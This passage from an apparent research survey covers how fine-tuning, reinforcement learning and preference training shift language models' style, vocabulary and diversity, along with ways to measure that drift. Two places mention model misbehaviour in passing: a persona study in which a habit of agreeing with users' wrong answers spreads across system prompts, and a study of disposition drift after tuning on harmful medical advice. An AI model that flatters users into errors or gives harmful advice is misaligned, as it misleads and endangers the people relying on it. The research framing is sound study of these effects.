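Simpler grammatical profiles need only a program that labels parts of speech. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares essays that people wrote themselves with essays written by models, and reports that the model essays had half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. More detailed profiles need a full grammar. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) uses one to classify the constructions in *New York Times* articles and in imitations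 by six models. A separate score, DIALIGN, measures dialect.

A difference between model and human writing is hard to interpret without a measure of how much human writing varies. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* measures this variation by comparing two consecutive passages from the same human text. It then divides the average difference between model and human writing by the standard error of the differences between those human passages. If authors often go from 10 nominalisations per 1,000 words to 16 within a few pages, a model that uses 14 after a passage with 10 is not unusual.

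Profiles show a developer which habit has changed, but they depend on the list of features and on parsing software, which may fail on the badly broken sentences that matter most. They also don't detect false statements whose structure matches human writing.

### Diversity

A model's texts may each seem normal but be too similar to one another. The simplest measure of variety, distinct-$n$, divides the number of different $n$-word sequences by the total number. "The cat saw the cat" has three different words out of five and three different word pairs out of four, so its distinct-1 is 0.6 and its distinct-2 is 0.75.

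Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and average the similarity between all pairs of answers. They can measure similarity by counting shared word sequences or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Counting shared sequences misses the same joke told in new words, while comparing embeddings may miss a style that stays the same across topics.

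Variety within a text is different from variety between texts, since a model can use a rich vocabulary in every essay and still use much the same vocabulary each time. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* compared creative texts using MTLD, which measures how long a passage can go before its vocabulary becomes repetitive. Model-written texts in the largest group scored 191, and human texts scored 97. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) measured variation between texts and found that the variance in linguistic complexity across online writing fell sharply after the launch of ChatGPT.

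Even for a single collection of text, "diversity" can mean how many words it contains or how evenly it uses them. Hill numbers cover both. If $p_i$ is the share of word $i$, the Hill number of order $\alpha$ is

$$D_\alpha = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

and the Rényi entropy is its logarithm, $H_\alpha = \log_2 D_\alpha$. Order 0 counts the different words. Higher orders give more weight to common words. Order 2 is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where the sum is the chance that two randomly drawn words are the same. Order 1 (from Shannon entropy) and order infinity (one divided by the largest share) are limits of the formula. If a text uses all its words equally often, every order gives the number of words.

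Suppose a model writes restaurant reviews containing 100 adjectives in total. Before training, it uses "good" 55 times and nine other adjectives 5 times each. After training, it uses five adjectives 20 times each.

| Hill number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 (different adjectives) | 10 | 5 |
| Order 1 | 5.3 | 5 |
| Order 2 | 3.1 | 5 |
| Order infinity | 1.8 | 5 |

The model has lost half its adjectives, yet the order-2 number has risen by more than 60% because "good" no longer dominates. Either figure alone would be misleading. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, found that the two measures also moved in opposite directions in GPT-2 models trained on their own output. The same pattern appeared when fine-tuning on human text improved the model's predictions, so the pattern alone isn't a sign of damage.

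Researchers also need to say where in the process they measure diversity. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes the spread of a model's next-token probabilities from the variety of its finished outputs. In its experiments, supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the two differently.

### Classifiers and human readers

A classifier combines many features into one test. Researchers train it on labelled texts from two sources, then check how often it correctly identifies the source of new texts. If its accuracy is no better than 50% on texts from two versions of a model, those features show no detectable drift. Reinhart and colleagues' classifiers usually distinguished human text from a particular model's with 93 to 98% accuracy, though one simpler type was only about 75% accurate on the base models.

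The same classifiers did much worse on scientific abstracts from GPT-3.5, and those trained on base-model text fell to 50%. Text edited by a model is also harder to classify. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.65 for a classifier separating original scientific writing from model-modified versions, meaning that it ranked a random modified text above a random original 65% of the time. When a classifier fails on a new kind of text, the cause may be its training rather than an absence of drift.

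Differences in style between models can also be mistaken for drift. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* reports that reviews by six models formed separate clusters on a map of their style. This shows that the models differ from one another, but to show that training changed a model's style, researchers need to compare it with its base model or an earlier version.

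Human readers can notice changes in meaning, broken references and irritating habits that nobody thought to count. The picture game showed why they are needed, since the trained listener could follow captions that confused people. Researchers can ask readers to use a text as well as rate it, and they can test part of a chain of thought in a similar way. But readers are slow and expensive, and their expectations affect their ratings. Participants in an online study by Juzek and Ward seemed wary of abstracts that used "delve" in the opening sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT.

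### What can distort the results

Text length affects many measures of drift. A longer text repeats common words more, which lowers distinct-$n$, but it also has more chances to include any given marker word. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that models had helped with 54% of Methods sections in December 2025, but the estimate was 32% when they looked at random 255-word extracts. In Srivastava's main experiment, GPT-2's vocabulary shrank by 24% when measured over 13,000 words and by 43% over longer samples.

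The prompts used to generate comparison text also affect estimates of model use. Holzwarth and colleagues describe two studies of the same computer science abstracts from early 2024. Both compared the abstracts with text that models had been prompted to write, but one estimated model use at 35% and the other at 18%.

Sampling settings can produce what looks like drift even when the weights haven't changed. If a model assigns equal probability to 100 tokens and the program samples only from the top 20, the order-2 entropy falls by 2.3 bits. Srivastava therefore measured every model with the same sampling settings. Even so, one Qwen model came with a default penalty on repeated words, which affected all of its samples.

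Measured drift can depend just as much on whether a model reasons before answering. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, studied changes in behaviour rather than style after fine-tuning on harmful medical advice. With reasoning off, a Qwen model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share of the training advice grew, but with reasoning on, they showed no detectable shift until that share reached 90%.

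Low perplexity shows only that a text is predictable to a particular model, not that it is well written. Juzek and Ward used the base and chat versions of Llama 2 to score human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them, with lower scores for more predictable text. The base version gave almost equal scores, 1.62 for the human abstracts and 1.63 for ChatGPT's, while the chat version gave 1.05 for the human abstracts and 0.89 for ChatGPT's. A researcher who used the chat version's scores to measure quality would conclude that ChatGPT wrote better abstracts than the scientists did.

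Using a language model as a judge carries the same risk. Kaplan argues that a fixed judge's biases cancel out when it rates a model before and after a change, as long as they affect both sets of answers equally. That condition holds if the judge scores every answer too high by the same amount, but not if it favors answers containing the word "tapestry", because this bias raises the score of whichever version uses the word more. Replacing the judge between measurements removes even this partial protection, because the scores can then change when the model hasn't.

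### A minimal protocol

No single study above provides a complete method, but together they suggest a reasonable minimum:

1. Choose the reference before looking at the results. For human language, use texts from before late 2022 or texts whose authorship is certain. To find out which training stage caused a change, keep a copy of the model from before and after each stage.
2. Give every model the same prompts, covering several registers. Where possible, prompt with the first part of a human text and keep the author's continuation for comparison.
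3. Fix the sampling settings, system prompt and reasoning mode, and publish them. Check the model's defaults for hidden penalties.
4. Compare texts of equal length, and report changes in answer length separately.
5. Run a null test by comparing two sets of outputs from the same unchanged model. Do the same with two sets of human texts. Any drift has to stand out from these differences.
6. Compare results prompt by prompt. Ten answers to one prompt are not ten independent pieces of evidence, so calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts. Kaplan found that most of the noise came from the model and not the judge, which makes extra prompts a better investment than a better judge.
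7. Add a known amount of drift, for example by mixing altered texts into 1%, 5% and 10% of the outputs, and find the smallest amount that the test detects. If the real comparison finds nothing, report how large a change it could have missed.
8. Report word frequencies, a grammatical profile and at least two orders of diversity separately, plus KL divergence if the probabilities are available. Then have people who don't know which model wrote each text check whether it is clear and whether it still means what it should.

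## What does training on narrow or skewed text do to a model's language?

Imitation is the easiest cause of drift to study because researchers can inspect the text the model learns from. It teaches the model a new register, but it can also weaken registers missing from that text or lead the model to use the new register on unrelated prompts.

### How imitation moves probability

At each position, SFT raises the score of the token in the example and lowers the scores of all other tokens. If the model gives token $a$ a probability of $\pi(a)$ and the example contains $a^*$, one gradient step changes the scores by

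$$\Delta s_a = \eta\,(\mathbf{1}\{a = a^*\} - \pi(a))$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the bracketed 1 counts only for the token in the example. Averaged over many examples, these changes cancel out only when each token's probability equals its share of the data.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on letters, of which 95% are formal and 5% casual, and the prompts give no hint of which to write. If the model writes formally with probability $p$, its average loss from the choice of register is

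$$-0.95 \ln p - 0.05 \ln(1-p)$$

If 95% of the training examples use one of two forms and the model gives that form probability $p$, the average loss is 0.693 at $p = 0.5$, falls to its minimum of 0.199 at 0.95 and rises to 0.240 at 0.99. Training therefore copies the skew without exaggerating it. The same arithmetic applies to the American spellings that dominate the tuning datasets Nayeem and Rafiei examined.

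After training, sampling can exaggerate the skew. A program that always picks the most likely option would write every letter formally. If the first word determined whether a letter was formal or casual, a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, would reduce the casual share from 5% to 0.3%.

Now suppose the model could also write letters in verse, with probability $\beta$, and the training data contains no verse. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a simplified case like this one, with one old kind of text and one new kind. When training uses only the new kind, the loss contains the term

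$$-\ln(1-\beta)$$

which is lowest at $\beta = 0$. Any probability left on verse is wasted. Mixing in a share $\lambda$ of the old text moves the best value of $\beta$ to $\lambda$, so the 5% of casual letters is what keeps the casual register at 5%.

When the training text contains no verse, the downward pressure on verse is proportional to the share of the model's output that is still verse. The pressure therefore weakens as verse becomes rare, and a short training run may leave some behind. Sullivan and Koller have proved that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) bounds how far a model drifts from the text it imitates, but such a bound does not preserve a register that the text leaves out.

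Real prompts usually give hints about which style fits, so a model can learn to answer a complaint formally and a text message casually. The company's data doesn't determine how the model should write a bedtime story, but the stories may change anyway because they depend on many of the same weights.

### Too little or too much variety

A model trained on a limited sample can end up more repetitive or more varied than the text it imitates. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures this with the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match and the reciprocal of the order-2 Hill number. The paper divides the model's collision probability by the target's, so a ratio above 1 means too little variety and below 1 means too much.

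Sampling error tends to reduce variety. Suppose people use "complex" and "intricate" equally often, which gives a collision probability (the chance that two random picks are the same word) of 0.5. One model trained on a small sample might learn a 70–30 split and another a 30–70 split. The splits average to 50–50, but each model has a collision probability of 0.58, a ratio of 1.16 to the human value.

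The starting point can have the opposite effect. If people choose "complex" 90% of the time and a barely trained model still splits the two words evenly, the ratio is $0.5/0.82$, or 0.61.

The researchers tested this on two synthetic languages whose exact probabilities they knew. For each language, they trained 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes, for a total of 20,000 models. In the first language, the models started from random weights, with their probability spread widely over 1,024 tokens. Their output was too varied at the smallest sample size, 32,000 sequences, and too repetitive over most of the range up to a million.

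In the second language, the models had already learned to favour a small set of common tokens, and they were too repetitive even at the smallest sample size of 500 sequences. The two set-ups also differed in language and model size, so the starting point may not explain the whole difference.

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned four chat models on people's answers to three opinion surveys. Before tuning, three of the models typically had collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of the human level for every model and survey. Tuning on fewer examples could move the ratio away from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B, which started closest to human variety, rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered. On programming problems, two models started out more varied than people and two more repetitive, and tuning on human solutions moved all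 four towards the human level.

More data therefore gives a model the variety of its training text, which may be narrow. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the model has learned the right words. A model that chose "intricate" 90% of the time, where people choose "complex" 90% of the time, would have a perfect score.

### Learning a new register

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model a style thoroughly. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning English and Dutch models on questions and answers about specific works raised similarity scores for writing style and narrative voice from low or moderate levels to about 0.95. The models also reproduced much of the wording, and the test prompts resembled the training questions, so this result is close to an upper limit on what fine-tuning would do to style in general.

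Tuning can also correct a skew that a model inherited from pretraining. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past, partly by comparing the probabilities they assign to authentic period text and to alternatives. Models trained mainly on recent text could do worse than chance because they assigned higher probabilities to modern wording than to the authentic text. Fine-tuning on period text significantly improved the results of Qwen 2.5 7B. This correction counts as drift under the definition used here, though it was deliberate and useful.

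### Losing an old register

*Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) found that tuning chat models on pairs of translated sentences made them worse at following instructions about how formal a translation should be. The smallest, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, also lost 6 to 8 points on general benchmarks.

Elastic weight consolidation, a standard remedy that penalises changes to the weights most important for earlier abilities, recovered most of the general loss but not the control over formality. Only mixing in translation examples with formality instructions preserved that control. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's analysis would predict this, since a register keeps its share when the training data contains it.

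Models can appear to have forgotten things after training when they haven't. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) concludes that models tuned to reason in Greek had forgotten almost nothing they appeared to forget. In one case, a software bug had put a stray marker in front of correct answers, so the judge marked them wrong. Fixing the bug turned an apparent loss into a gain. Control over register stayed the same or improved in all the model families tested. The researchers had trained small add-on sets of weights (LoRA adapters) and left the original weights unchanged, which probably helped.

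A model that has stopped using a register by default may still be able to use it on request. Tests for forgetting should therefore include prompts that request the old register, as well as checking what the model writes without instructions.

### Carrying the new register into unrelated prompts

A model can also carry a trained habit into contexts that were not in its training data. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a Qwen model fine-tuned on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." The model still used both Spanish and capitals when the researchers replaced this instruction with "Be concise.", which had not appeared in training.

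They then repeated the tuning with the instruction "You always respond in Spanish." When the resulting model was given the instruction "Be concise." instead, most of its answers were in capitals but no longer in Spanish. This is probably because the training instruction already made Spanish likely, so reducing the loss required little change to the model's default language.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied how far such habits spread. They tuned two models on four behaviours, one of which was using the word "Goblin" in every answer. They trained a separate copy of each model for each behaviour under each of 15 system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message), 120 copies in all. They measured how much more often a behaviour appeared under its training prompt than, on average, under the others. If a model uses the word "Goblin" in 95%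 of answers under its training prompt and in 30% on average under the others, the gap is 65 percentage points.

Training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" made the goblin habit spread widely, while training under some of the more unusual prompts mostly kept it from spreading. The researchers could partly predict the spread before tuning by comparing the model's internal activations under the training prompt with those under its default settings. The habit tended to spread less when the difference was greater, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

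To test whether similarity to the default causes the spread, they first used ordinary web text to train a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. They then taught it new habits under that prompt. The gap for goblins shrank from 61.9 to 51.3 points, while the gap for agreeing with users' wrong answers shrank from 26.0 to 5.6. Similarity to the default therefore seems to matter, but much less for some habits than for others.

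Gentler training may not help contain a habit. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that the better a model learned a persona in one subject area, the more that persona spread to other areas. For a given pair of subjects, this relationship was about the same across model families, sizes and common training settings. Changing those settings generally reduced the spread only by making the model learn less of the intended behaviour. Those experiments compared subjects, while Zhao and colleagues compared system prompts, so a distinctive training prompt may still help.

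### Does training on a model's own answers preserve more?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually trains a model on text from another source, whereas reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers. Two studies from 2025 found that this on-policy training causes less forgetting.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They ran SFT and reinforcement learning with many settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. As the language models improved at the new task, their scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics.

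The researchers' explanation is that many policies can solve a task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the model's starting policy. Suppose a model answers "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" 30% of the time, "four" 10% and "5" 60%. Keeping only the correct answers and rescaling gives 75% "4" and 25% "four". The KL divergence from this distribution to the old one is $\ln(1/0.4) = 0.92$, the smallest value possible for a model that is always right. SFT on a teacher who always writes "four" would also make the model always right, but the divergence would be $\ln(1/0.1) = 2.30$.

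To test the link with forgetting, researchers trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, then checked how well the networks still recognised pictures of clothing. The KL divergence from the original network to the tuned one, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in the weights explained 34 to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

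SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers trained on the correct labels that required the smallest KL divergence, so SFT was not inherently worse.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) compared the methods on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The SFT data contained only correct answers from a larger Llama model. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points, for the two larger models. A negative drop is a slight improvement.

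| Model and trained task | SFT: gain / drop | Reinforcement learning: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
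| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases, so the penalty doesn't explain the result. How recently the model had written the training data mattered more. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but SFT caused little or none when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

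Neither study explains why a larger shift on a new task should damage old abilities. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) offer one possible mechanism in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, and prove it for a very simple model that chooses a single word. Suppose the right answer to a question is no, and the model gives "no" and "nope" 26% each and "yes" and "yeah" 24% each. Its top choice is then a correct one. The model is next trained on another task, where the teacher's examples are all correct but always use "yes" rather than "yeah". The 48% for the wrong answer might now split into 40% for "yes" and 8% for "yeah", which makes "yes" the top word, so the model gets the original question wrong.

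In that model, if a policy starts with no preference between equivalent words, reinforcement learning never creates one. But real language models start with many preferences, and the paper's update formula implies that reinforcement learning can strengthen them, because the score of each correct wording rises in proportion to its current probability. In the arithmetic example, the score of "4" would rise three times as much as the score of "four", so the gap between them would grow. A policy can therefore stay fairly close to its base model and still overuse wordings the base model already favored.

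### How far the result holds

The link between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker in other experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across their two smaller models. When they trained the small Llama model on general knowledge, SFT on another model's answers produced a larger KL divergence than SFT on its own earlier answers (48.4 against 39.3) but a smaller drop on other tasks (28.9 points against 34.6). *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though each comparison included only six tuned models.

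Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that handle both images and text on five recent, varied tasks in sequence. The models lost earlier abilities under both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. A KL penalty on the current task did not prevent the loss, and it made new tasks harder to learn.

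Luo and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how much the model changes on the old tasks' prompts. The change on the new task predicts forgetting well only when the tasks are similar. In the earlier example, a small change in how the model writes letters might be a poor predictor of how much its bedtime stories have changed.

These comparisons also did not measure language drift, because they scored correct answers and completed tasks. A model could keep all its benchmark scores while its prose became stiffer or it lost the ability to write in a dialect.

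### Fluency and machine-translated text

In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2026) measured the models' language directly. Many languages have few conversations suitable for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so developers often machine-translate English ones. The translations tend to carry traces of English phrasing, known as translationese, and models trained on them learn those traces.

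The researchers started with NorMistral 11B, a base model with extra pretraining in Norwegian. They fine-tuned one copy on a machine-translated set of conversations. They fine-tuned another briefly on 1,000 English conversations to teach it to answer prompts, then trained it with reinforcement learning on its own Norwegian answers. A language model judged those answers for general quality rather than fluency specifically.

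Five native speakers were asked to compare only the fluency of the models' answers to 100 prompts. The model trained with reinforcement learning won 67.5% of its comparisons with the model trained on translations, counting ties as half a win. About a third of those comparisons were ties, and the difference came mainly from occasional translationese in otherwise fluent text.

The judge, Mistral Nemo, wrote much worse Norwegian than the model it helped to train, which beat it 91.8% of the time. In further tests with eight different judges, the researchers measured fluency with an automatic score that agreed with the speakers' clear preferences 85.5% of the time. The judges scored between 39 and 84, but the models trained with them all scored between 92 and 94. A judge only chooses among answers written by the model being trained, so its own awkward phrasing never enters the training text.

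Translating just the 1,000 English conversations into Norwegian before the brief first stage lowered the final model's fluency score from 94.2 to 91.0. Better translations lowered fluency less. After SFT on the larger set of conversations, scores ranged from 68.2 with a small, older translation model to 85.7 with the best one available.

The main comparison changed both the training method and the source of the wording, so it can't separate their effects. Separating them would require SFT on conversations written by Norwegians, and the lack of such data motivated the study.

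## How do human ratings and reward models change a model's style?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match the proportions in its data. Preference training instead pushes the model toward high-scoring answers, so a slight lean in people's ratings can become a near-constant habit.

### From comparisons to a reward

To turn people's comparisons into a reward, developers usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

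$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Solving it for the difference gives

$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln \frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)}$$

An even split means a gap of zero, and a 75–25 split means a gap of $\ln 3$, or 1.10. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, found a much weaker preference. In 52.4% of comparisons, their raters chose the abstract with more of the words that a tuned model overuses. That rate corresponds to a gap of $\ln(0.524/0.476)$, or about 0.096.

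### How a faint taste becomes a strong habit

The policy then trains to earn a high reward while paying a KL penalty for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

To find the best policy, define a new distribution that multiplies each old probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$:

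$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \ln(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)) + \beta \ln Z$. When we put this into the first equation, $\pi_0$ cancels out and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy does not affect the first term, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, is designed to reach the same optimum.

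For any two answers, $Z$ cancels and the formula describes how the odds change:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times e^{(r(A) - r(B))/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a reward gap of 0.096 multiplies the odds of writing the slightly preferred version by 1.10, which matches the raters' odds of 52.4 to 47.6. A smaller $\beta$ increases this factor to $1.10^{1/\beta}$. The table shows how often an optimal policy would write the preferred version.

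| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share if it started at 50% | Share if it started at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 52.4% | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72.3% | 22.5% |
| 0.02 | about 120 | 99.2% | 93.1% |

These figures are an illustration, because Juzek and Ward did not train a model on their ratings. Real training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, and developers often rescale rewards, which changes the effect of a given $\beta$. A reward model could also miss such a small difference or exaggerate it. The raters compared whole abstracts, so the gap of 0.096 doesn't measure the effect of any single word.

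The same arithmetic applies when neither answer is better. Suppose 60% of raters like short answers and 40% like long ones. The reward gap is 0.405. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that began by writing both equally often would end up writing short answers 98% of the time. Long answers would almost disappear from the model's output, although no rater asked for that.

### Do raters like the words that models overuse?

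Juzek and Ward first looked for words that became more common after tuning. They took 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue each one from its midpoint. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base version, and it used 813 of those more often than the scientists did in the second halves they actually wrote.

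Many of the largest percentage increases are based on very few occurrences. The base model used "nuanced" about once in all its text, a rate of 0.6 per million, so a second use would have roughly halved the increase. "Radar" rose by about 2,600% because several of the abstracts were about radar and the tuned model kept mentioning it. The figure for "underscore" is more reliable because the base model used that word several times.

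The comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, because Meta also gave the tuned version SFT and safety training. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these other steps is known to cause overuse. That is a weak reason to rule them out, since SFT can teach a style thoroughly. The case that preference training causes the overuse therefore depends mostly on whether raters prefer the overused words.

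To test this, the researchers had the tuned model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. They discarded versions containing notorious words such as "realm", which raters might have recognised, and scored the rest by how heavily each used the words that had become more common after tuning. They then chose 30 pairs, each matching a high-scoring version of an abstract with a low-scoring one of similar length.

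The researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire raters there. They asked each person to judge 20 pairs. They excluded 187 people, mostly for failing attention checks, and kept 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings.

The result of 52.4% passes a chi-square test ($p < 0.01$), but that test assumes the ratings are independent, and each rater judged many pairs while each pair received about 135 ratings. The researchers also ran a regression that allows for differences between raters and between pairs. Its z-score of 33.2 compares the average of 0.524 with zero, when the relevant comparison is with 0.5. The implied standard error is about 0.016, which gives a z-score of about 1.5 against an even split. This is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the preference may not be real.

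The results for "nuanced" also don't fit the theory well. Raters chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained the word, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. They may have come to associate "nuanced" with AI, as people have with "delve". The researchers noticed this pattern after the experiment, so it needs a new test.

If raters do prefer the words that models overuse, it is still unclear why. People who skim an unfamiliar text may treat certain words as signs of quality. Another possible explanation is that raters tend to be young, and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before language models arrived. Some commentators have suggested that the words come from the raters' own dialects of English, but follow-up work has not confirmed this.

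### Typicality bias

A chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee might tell the same one each time, which a taste for particular words can't explain. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute this loss of variety to typicality bias, a tendency for raters to prefer familiar and predictable text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge easily read text as more truthful.

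The researchers measure how typical an answer is by its probability under the base model. They split the reward into the answer's real quality and a bonus for typicality:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$$

Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so among them, training raises the old distribution to a power greater than 1.

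Suppose a base model produces three equally good jokes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The order-2 Hill number, which measures the effective number of jokes, falls from 2.6 to 1.6.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for an answer's correctness and its overall helpfulness. It uses 6,874 pairs in which both answers respond to the same prompt and have equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer with the higher average log-probability per token under a base model. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. A difference of one standard deviation in this log-probability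 multiplied an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47.

This is good evidence of a link, but two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or relevance, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text may be a preference for better writing.

The estimated $\alpha$ also has to be divided by the answer's length before it goes into the formula, because it describes a bonus based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the exponent becomes $1 + \alpha/(\beta T)$. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 1.38 for a 15-token joke but only 1.03 for a 200-token answer. A bias of the measured size could make a model's jokes noticeably less varied, but it would hardly affect its essays unless the penalty were much weaker.

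The researchers also used five base models to score the answers in four preference datasets. In 52% to 62% of comparisons, the models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This is weaker evidence because the test did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one dataset.

Skobelev and colleagues point out that even a perfectly estimated reward would still include the raters' preference for the conventional, so more ratings would not remove this bias.

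Typicality bias is also a poor explanation for the overuse of "nuanced". Raising a distribution to a power greater than one makes common wordings more common and rare ones rarer, and the base model almost never used that word. Overuse of a rare word therefore probably has a different cause from telling the same joke repeatedly.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no training. For example, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. A model with little variety responds to a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but the most typical response to a request for five with probabilities is a list of different jokes.

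They measured variety as one minus the average similarity between the answers' embeddings, shown here as a percentage and averaged over the models they tested.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list produced most of the gain in diversity, especially for jokes. Human raters saw a similar pattern when they scored pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Pairs scored 1.83 when the prompt asked for a single joke, 2.93 when it asked for a list, and 3.01 when it asked for a list with probabilities.

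Asking the model for probabilities matters more when the aim is to match a particular distribution. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to name US states, a plain list gave every state equal weight, and its KL divergence from the states' frequencies in a large web collection was 0.438. Asking for probabilities as well reduced the divergence to 0.139.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from asking for probabilities. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage when asked for all the answers and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 92.4% and 93.8%. The benefit seems to come from listing answers, though asking for probabilities sometimes helps too.

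*Verbalized Sampling* shows that tuned models still have much of their old variety. The variety score of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after DPO when it wrote one answer at a time. Asking the tuned model for a list of answers with probabilities raised the score to about 15%. This method uses extra tokens and can lower the quality of smaller models' answers.

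### When reward models exaggerate people's tastes

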